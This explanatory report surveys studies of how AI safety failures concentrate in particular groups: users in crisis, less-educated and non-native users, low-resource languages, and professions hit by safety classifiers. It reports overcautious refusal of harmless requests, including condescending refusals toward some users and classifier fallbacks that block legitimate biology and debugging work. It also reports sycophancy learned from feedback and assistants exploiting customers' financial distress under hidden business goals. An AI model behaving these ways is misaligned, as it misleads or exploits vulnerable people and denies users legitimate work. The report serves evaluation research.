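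OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The episode supports part of the explanation, because users' approval probably helped push a widely used model towards harmful replies. It doesn't show that the harm was confined to a few people. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone is unknown.

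Training on approval can produce odd side effects as well as harmful ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to attract Love Reactions, a button that users press on messages they like. Messages with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" had tended to attract these reactions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes repeated the word over and over.

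*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the model, received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, since many of them said they regretted it.

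Developers rarely train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, however. They often train a *preference model*, which learns to predict which replies people prefer and is then used to score new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and used the model to select from up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so the model didn't favor disempowering replies, but it did little to reduce them.

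*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reward for agreement varies between datasets. It examined three datasets in which people chose between pairs of replies. In HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that the 2024 experiment used as safety data, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims, which is not a fault.

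But the averages hid large differences. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model trained on such data could learn to correct some people and flatter others, even if the average preference for flattery was weak.

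According to a mathematical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring replies. The average score of sycophantic replies can therefore be a poor guide to whether training will increase sycophancy. In tests for *One Bias After Another* (2026), all five current scoring models gave higher scores to replies that agreed with a user's incorrect answer in more than 24% of cases, and the worst did so in 63%.

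Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, adding a matching profile just before the user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, which is consistent with the therapy experiment. This doesn't show that feedback training was the cause, and a conversation with a different person's details also raised the rate. None of these studies tested whether training on real users' feedback produces a model that harms only a few of them. Researchers have observed the separate elements of this effect in real systems, but have so far seen the full effect only in simulation.

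### People in crisis

People in distress are a small share of a chatbot's users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is 560,000.

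The company had just updated GPT-5 to handle such conversations better. It tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type and measured how often each version's replies followed the company's guidelines. It also estimated how much non-compliant replies had decreased in real use.

| Type of conversation | Compliant before | Compliant after | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use |
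|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

OpenAI deliberately tested conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the 9% rate after the update doesn't mean ChatGPT was failing 9% of suicidal users. The size of the improvement may be misleading too. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that existing models were handling poorly, so almost any different model would look better on them. Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, a smaller but still substantial improvement. They agreed with one another 71% to 77%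 of the time.

The figures for real use show relative changes without a starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that non-compliant replies went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. OpenAI's published figures do not include a failure rate among the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning.

Suppose the model gave a seriously inadequate reply to 1% of these 1.2 million users each week. That would be 12,000 people, but only 0.0015% of all weekly users. The failures would be an even smaller share of messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a 1% failure rate on those messages would be one failure in every 200,000 messages overall. That is the lowest rate OpenAI expects Deployment Simulation to measure, so measuring these failures requires a separate test focused on this group of users.

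The number of people in crisis is uncertain. OpenAI compares detecting them to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Some people also show signs of distress only gradually, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to catch risks that emerge over time.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of user vulnerability and for potential to disempower the user. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Of all the conversations, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations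 a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software accounted for around 40% of all conversations, which considerably lowered the overall rate.

Disempowerment potential also rose steadily with the user's vulnerability. The study's summary doesn't give the rate of severe reality distortion among the most vulnerable users, but it can be at most r / w, or about 23%. The true rate is presumably lower, since other users can also hold delusions or receive false information.

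These ratings are less direct than a count of bad replies because they measure the potential for harm, which depends partly on what the user asks for. The same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same conversation, so a dramatic conversation might have scored high on both. People in distress also tend to discuss different subjects from people writing code. The researchers did find signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a lower bound, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot about it.

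Ratings of older conversations suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. High-risk subjects became more common in rated conversations, but disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole increase. Users may have become more willing to talk about their difficulties, or the people who leave ratings may have changed.

### Less education, less English and less money

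Users who are not in crisis can also get worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models the same multiple-choice questions with different descriptions of the user attached. The questions included 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 about school science. All were in English, so the models were responding to the user descriptions rather than to the language of the questions.

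On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all gave significantly fewer correct answers when the description suggested a less educated user or a non-native English speaker. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. The science results were more mixed, and GPT-4's small declines for less educated users could have been due to chance.

Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it had no description of the user. If such speakers made up 1% of users and everyone else had the 3.61% rate, the overall rate would be only 3.68%. The model often answered the same questions correctly for other users. When the researchers reviewed the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.74% of its responses to less educated users. The other two models rarely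 refused anyone and were no more likely to refuse these users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human feedback may be partly responsible. People who know little about a subject may give higher ratings to answers that confirm their misconceptions, and training could then teach a model to give such answers to users who seem less educated. Training might also teach it to refuse to answer these users to avoid misinforming them. But the experiment didn't compare models before and after feedback training, and prejudices in the text the models learned from could have the same effect. The user descriptions were often caricatures written by a language model, and real users seldom introduce themselves this way. All three models are now badly out of date.

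Newer tests show that the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of vulnerability. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a business gives its customer-service assistant a secret objective. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models normally recommended, then told the model to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time until it was told to promote the voucher, and then used the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

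Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or financial difficulties to do so. The researchers compared customers who mentioned a problem with customers who said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Across nine open models, the hidden goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money problems than for those without them. For distressed customers, the extra increase was 6.7 points. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were slightly less likely to be exploited than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no clear difference. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal, so this behaviour is not inevitable in a capable model.

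The immediate cause here was an instruction from the business, and the experiment did not test whether feedback training made the models more willing to follow it. As in the therapy experiment, a personal disclosure changed the advice the user received. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise exploitative sales pitches from the assistant's reply alone, and they were right 79% of the time, while general-purpose language models averaged no more than 62%. The trained classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training examples, so an auditor whose classifier was trained only on customers in financial trouble might miss the exploitation of anxious customers.

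## Failure rates that differ by language

An evaluator can usually tell what language a message is in, so language groups are among the easier ones to test, but safety tests leave out most languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, except for a handful with plentiful digital text. Researchers call these languages *high-resource* and call those with little digital text *low-resource*, however many people speak them.

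A high measured failure rate in a language can have several causes. The model may have had too little safety training in that language, or it may detect that a request is harmful and answer anyway. A faulty translation may change what the test asks, and a grader that reads the language poorly may miscount the failures. These two errors distort the measurement without making the model less safe. In a finished product, the filters around the model can also fail. The Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both, and advises developers to test the model and the product separately.

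### Harm that a model registers but does not refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models in 23 languages. They classified languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as high-resource, those below 0.1% as low-resource, and the rest as medium-resource. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language.

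On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they answered most requests in those languages, harmful or harmless. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
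|---|---|---|---|
| Ten high-resource languages, average | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 66.6% | 20.8% |

The average for low-resource languages hides large differences between them. Qwen refused almost no harmful requests in Amharic, and it refused them less often than Llama in Swahili but more often in Yoruba. Its Yoruba figure looks better than it is, because Qwen also refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests and so barely distinguished them from harmful ones.

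A pooled rate would hide nearly all of this difference between languages. If 1% of harmful requests were in low-resource languages and the rest in high-resource ones, the overall refusal rate would be 87.5%, only 0.4 points lower than if every request were in a high-resource language.

Aziz and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to recognise harmful requests in these languages or recognised them and answered anyway. As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers separately averaged the activations for harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and scored each new request by how far its activations lay along it.

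These scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. The AUC, the measure used for the x-ray models, was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model answered most harmful requests. But harmful requests in low-resource languages tended to have lower scores, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When the researchers strengthened the signal, the models refused more of these requests.

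The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to build a small classifier that decided which requests needed a stronger signal. The classifier raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless requests rose only to 12.7%.

A third of the harmful requests still got an answer, and the reasons differed between models. For Gemma, the classifier wrongly labelled 93.7% of the answered requests as harmless. For Qwen, it correctly labelled about two thirds of them as harmful, but the model answered despite the stronger signal. The paper's title is somewhat too sweeping because a weak refusal signal explains only some of the failures, although the models clearly had usable information about harm in low-resource languages.

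An automated grader, GPT-4o-mini, labeled which replies were refusals. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 600. It mislabeled other replies as refusals more often than it missed real ones, so the true refusal rates may be lower than the published ones.

### West African and Indic languages

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a similar drop in a much larger commercial model. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The failure rate was therefore about 10% in English and 45% to 65% in the other four languages. The paper's discussion once gives the failure rate as 35% to 55%, but those are the refusal rates.

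The test's design could exaggerate the difference. The English requests were blunt, while the others included cultural context, so the comparison mixes the effect of language with the effect of wording. Faruna writes that the model also refused most English requests with such context, but gives no figure. The grader looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as a failure.

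Each language also had only 14 requests, so a single reply moves the rate by seven points. The 35% for Igala is about five refusals out of 14, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 61%. The ranking of the four languages could easily be due to chance. The gap between English and Igala is unlikely to be due to chance, but the wording and the grader could account for part of it.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 Indic languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless. The models produced 60,000 replies, and GPT-4o labelled each one as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

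Across the 12 Indic languages, 18.7% of replies were unsafe. English was not included in this average, so it does not show whether the models did better in English. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to almost 50% for Qwen 1.5. Languages differed less than models did. For a single model, the share of safe replies had a standard deviation of 4 to 14 percentage points across the languages. Hindi and Marathi had more safe replies, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous replies.

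In the study, a model's replies to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. But this is a demanding standard, because even if each reply independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A safe answer in one language and a refusal in another also count as a disagreement, even when both are acceptable.

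Refusals can be failures too. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, which would make it close to useless for a Punjabi speaker with ordinary questions. A test that counted only unsafe replies as failures would score these refusals as passes.

People checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's labels. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67. Because even careful human readers often disagreed about which replies were safe, small differences between languages in this study mean little.

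### Models that fail more often in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports many exceptions to the usual pattern. The researchers tested 61 model configurations, which were only 16 models run with different settings for how varied their replies are. Each configuration answered 315 harmful requests ten times in each of ten languages, giving about 1.9 million replies in all.

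In 22 of the configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok models failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models followed the expected pattern more closely and often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

English also had the highest failure rate when the researchers averaged over all the configurations. Grok strongly affected that average because it accounted for about a quarter of the configurations and had the highest failure rates. A reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that most models are least safe in English.

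Grok's failure rate was 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any of the low-resource languages, even after the researchers corrected for replies that suggested it had not understood the request. These made up 2.2% of the replies they checked. Without the correction, a model might seem safer in Bengali only because it does not understand the request.

#### Separating the model, the request and the language

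A failure rate alone cannot show whether the model is weak, the request is hard or the language causes difficulty. Zhang and colleagues separated these with *item response theory*, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In this case the models take the place of students, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

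P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How robust the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer this model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much difficulty the language adds to every request |
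| τ | How much extra difficulty this request has in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Take a model with θ = 3 and a request with β = 1 and α = 1. In English, the chance of a safe reply is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to 82%. If the request also has τ = 1.5 in that language, perhaps because of a bad translation, it falls to 50%. A less robust model, with θ = 1, would have the same 50% chance in English.

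The researchers could tell such cases apart because they had many models and requests. If most models do unusually badly on one request in Thai but handle other Thai requests normally, the method assigns the difficulty to τ. If only one model does worse across all the Thai requests, the method lowers that model's δ. The researchers chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in all the languages as reference points, to keep the scale the same across languages.

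Of the other 275 requests, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English, even after the researchers allowed for the general difficulty of the language. The figure was 34% for Swahili and 17% to 27% for the other seven languages. The requests with the largest gaps tended to be about theft, property crime and weapons. A model could therefore have a low overall failure rate in Javanese and still have a serious weakness on certain subjects.

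These request-specific gaps helped predict which replies would be safe. When the researchers held back a fifth of the data, the full method reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 without τ. When they held back a whole language, it still reached 0.875.

Measures of translation quality accounted for surprisingly little of the variation in τ, only about 1%. But a few translations were bad enough to spoil the test. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 translations, rated 40 as poor or unintelligible, and found notable problems in another 66. In one translation, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but a test that expects a refusal may record it as a failure.

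Some correct translations also failed to carry the meaning of the original. The native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ. Some of the 12 mentioned things specific to another country, such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is too small to show how often these mismatches matter.

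The researchers do not know why some models do worse in English. On a second set of requests, called XSafety, the same number of configurations showed this reversal (22 of 53), but they included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The effect therefore depends partly on the requests, so developers cannot treat it as a fixed feature of Grok or GPT.

Models also gave less consistent replies in low-resource languages. If a model refuses a request seven times out of ten, a test that collects only one reply will often record a pass. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting ten replies, whereas many of the other multilingual tests collected one.

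### Automated graders that misjudge a language

All these studies relied on automated graders, because few research teams have speakers of every language they test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes joint tests by government bodies from several countries. The models did about equally well across languages according to the automated graders, but human reviewers then found errors in the grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

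*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A third model graded the replies, and people then graded them again.

The people disagreed with the automated grader on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, they disagreed on no more than 5%. Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement even though it has far more digital text than Kiswahili, so the amount of text available in a language was a poor guide to grading error.

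The most common problem was a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The automated grader often passed these replies because of the warning. In Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, the models also produced more invented or meaningless text, which is hard to grade as either safe or unsafe.

Errors of this size can exceed the failure rate a test is meant to measure. Suppose a grader reports failures in 10% of replies in a language, and people disagree with it on 15% of replies. If all its errors are missed failures, the true rate is 25%. If every failure it reported was wrong, the other 5% of replies in dispute are missed failures, and the true rate is 5%. A developer who knows only the reported failure rate and the disagreement rate cannot tell where the true rate lies between 5% and 25%.

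Human grading also has weaknesses. Most languages in the joint tests had only a few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. But they could at least read the replies as a speaker of the language would.

Grading AI agents is even harder. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later joint exercise in which agents faced tasks that could lead to fraud or leaks of private information. Graders had to judge everything the agent did as well as its final reply. People disagreed with one automated grader on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

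Both graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. Correcting every language for leniency by the same amount would therefore make the Mandarin results less accurate, so the correction for each language has to be based on human checks in that language.

### False alarms and missed harm

Graders and safety filters can flag something harmless or miss something harmful. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, propose that evaluators report the rates of both errors for every language and dialect, each with the number of cases and a margin of error. They also want evaluators to report the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages as a main result.

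To show how this would work, they tested five open systems on public collections of messages in 11 languages. Some messages were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as those that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or explicit insults. The table compares a simple list of offensive words with two *guard models*, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content.

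| Language | Error | Word list | Qwen3Guard-8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Harmless messages flagged | 52.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| English | Hateful messages missed | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | Harmless messages flagged | 4.3% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Arabic | Hateful messages missed | 100% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Harmless messages flagged | 0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |
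| Hindi in Latin letters | Hateful messages missed | 100% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

The word list flagged none of the Hindi messages, so it would look perfect in Hindi if an evaluator reported only false alarms. It failed because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the messages were in Latin letters, as informal Hindi online often is. Evaluators may therefore need separate results for each script as well as each language.

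In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages than in any of the other ten languages and missed more hateful ones than in any language except Hindi. Raising the threshold for flagging a message would reduce the false alarms but let even more hateful messages through.

A more capable model did not improve hate speech detection in every language. Sabadin and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each system ranked hateful messages above harmless ones. In nine of the 11 languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest guard model to 0.81 for the larger Qwen3Guard-8B from the same family. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. The average over all 11 languages would still have risen from about 0.63 to 0.77. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the messages were not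 especially unclear.

An overall false-alarm rate for a language can likewise hide differences between its dialects. Sabadin and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English.

Measured error rates will differ somewhat between languages by chance alone. If a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and evaluators test 100 cases per language, the best and worst measured rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 cases per language, the expected gap is 4.6 points. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the observed gap and the gap expected from chance. By this standard, the large differences in missed hate exceeded what chance would explain, but the differences in false alarms for the two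 larger guard models did not.

The test has important limits. The guard models were built to judge requests to AI assistants under a broad safety policy, so moderating hate speech is outside their intended use. None of the 11 languages is low-resource in the strict sense. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour online, and have declared an interest in the approach. However, the argument for reporting both kinds of error doesn't depend on that approach, and the tests used public data and open models.

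### How far the pattern holds

Models often fail more in low-resource languages, but the evidence doesn't show that every model is less safe in them. The strongest evidence for higher failure rates comes from Aziz and colleagues, who tested three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All three refused far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues tested only closed commercial models and found that the pattern varied by model family. The two studies had no models in common, so the different results could come from the models' size, their safety training or the requests.

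The joint tests also give mixed results. In the conversational tests, where human judgements decided the final scores, models usually did slightly worse outside English, generally by no more than 10% to 15%. This was true in Japanese and Mandarin as well as in languages with less text. On privacy, models did worse in English than in other languages. One model's rate of acceptable replies was about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the second model's was about 14 points lower.

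In the agent tests, Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and types of risk. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, but the advantage held for only one of the two agents. Each agent had just 156 tasks per language, so three tasks could change the pass rate by about two percentage points. The pass rates are also a weaker measure of safety than they appear, because an agent could fail by mishandling a harmless task, and errors in translating the software tools caused some of those failures.

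Developers therefore have good reason to test low-resource languages first, but they cannot estimate a model's failure rate from the amount of text in a language. They also cannot skip languages with plentiful text, given the results for Grok in English and for the graders in Japanese. A pooled figure, such as Anthropic's for seven languages, does not show which languages a model handles badly. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separate results for each language, and for each dialect or script where relevant, along with the level of disagreement between raters. It also advises developers to check automated graders in each language before relying on them.

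## Failure rates that differ by profession and by tool

Few users mention their profession, so the subject of a request is often the best clue to it. A safeguard triggered by certain subjects will therefore affect some professions far more than others, as happened with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. They covered requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

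Whether a fallback counts as a failure depends on the test. A safety test would count the fallback as a success if the request was dangerous. For a biologist doing legitimate work, the fallback is a failure of service, even when the safeguard works as Anthropic designed it.

### What a 5% average permits

Suppose a profession accounts for 1% of sessions. Even with an average fallback rate of 5%, every one of that profession's sessions could involve a fallback, and the rate for everyone else would be about 4%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), urges Anthropic to get the average down to 1% and then to 0.1%. The profession could still have a fallback in every session at 1%, but in at most 10% of its sessions at 0.1%.

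Outside tests suggest that nearly all requests failed in some kinds of work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI used the programming interface (API), which refuses flagged requests unless the developer has set up a fallback. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in a broad index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks with checkable results, evaluators reported refusals on about 35%. All three tested the same model, so the mix of subjects probably explains most of the difference.

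The 35% is hard to reconcile with the exam's other results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, 17.6% of those in which Opus took over, and 22.0% overall, which is possible only if Opus took over in about 15% of tasks. According to Snorkel AI, version 1.1 of the exam has 122 tasks across 55 sub-industries, or about two in each, which is too few to break down either percentage reliably by profession.

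Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports both kinds of score for the next version.

| Test | Opus's answers included | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a broad set of work tasks (Fable 5) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (Fable 5) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
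| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks (Fable 5.1) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Fable 5's science score dropped by more than 37 points, which took it from second place to 94th, but its overall index hardly moved. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names four benchmarks that the model's refusals mainly affected. The overall index would therefore have misled a chemist, though a lawyer could have relied on it.

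These figures don't measure the share of a working biologist's sessions that involve a fallback. Biologists also write emails and fill in grant forms, which science benchmarks leave out, so their fallback rate per request should be lower than on the benchmarks. But a session counts if even one request triggers a classifier. If each request had an independent 10% chance of triggering one, about 65% of ten-request sessions would include a fallback.

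Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the classifiers check files, search results, the chatbot's memory and material from connected services, as well as the user's messages. A biologist's stored notes could therefore trigger a fallback in a conversation about something else. After a fallback, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so one flagged request can affect many replies.

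### Intended blocks and false positives

Anthropic intends to block harmful requests and *dual-use* ones, which could serve good or bad purposes. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, it deliberately blocked almost everything at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

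A false-positive rate doesn't count requests that a classifier is meant to block. Because Anthropic treats virology as dual-use, a classifier could redirect every request from a virologist and still have no false positives. Virologists deciding whether they can use the model need to know how often the classifier redirects their legitimate work, for any reason.

Anthropic has a serious argument for accepting these failures. Misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Mowshowitz adds that without Fable 5, everyone would have had Opus all the time, so a downgrade in 5% of cases was still an improvement. That holds for the average user. A biologist who kept getting Opus was little worse off than before the release, but also gained little from it. A smaller drawback was that, as of September,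 Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifier blocked before any reply, to discourage attacks, and charged separately for Opus's answer.

### How the safeguards changed

On June 12, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that this classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

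Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on the company's tests of professional work. In its software test, "integration" means connecting systems, and "observability" means using a running system's logs and measurements to find faults.

| Kind of work | Success rate in June | Success rate after the return |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
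| Software: observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall software score fell by about ten points, nearly all of it from debugging. Anthropic had warned that debugging could be affected, so the classifier is the most likely cause. Consultants would hardly have noticed the change, but Luta Security, a security firm, complained that it slowed down defenders.

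Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

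Biology fallbacks could fall by 85% overall without any improvement for researchers. Suppose 90 of every 100 fallbacks came from health and school questions and 10 from research laboratories. If the update removed 85 of the 90 and none of the 10, the total would fall by 85%.

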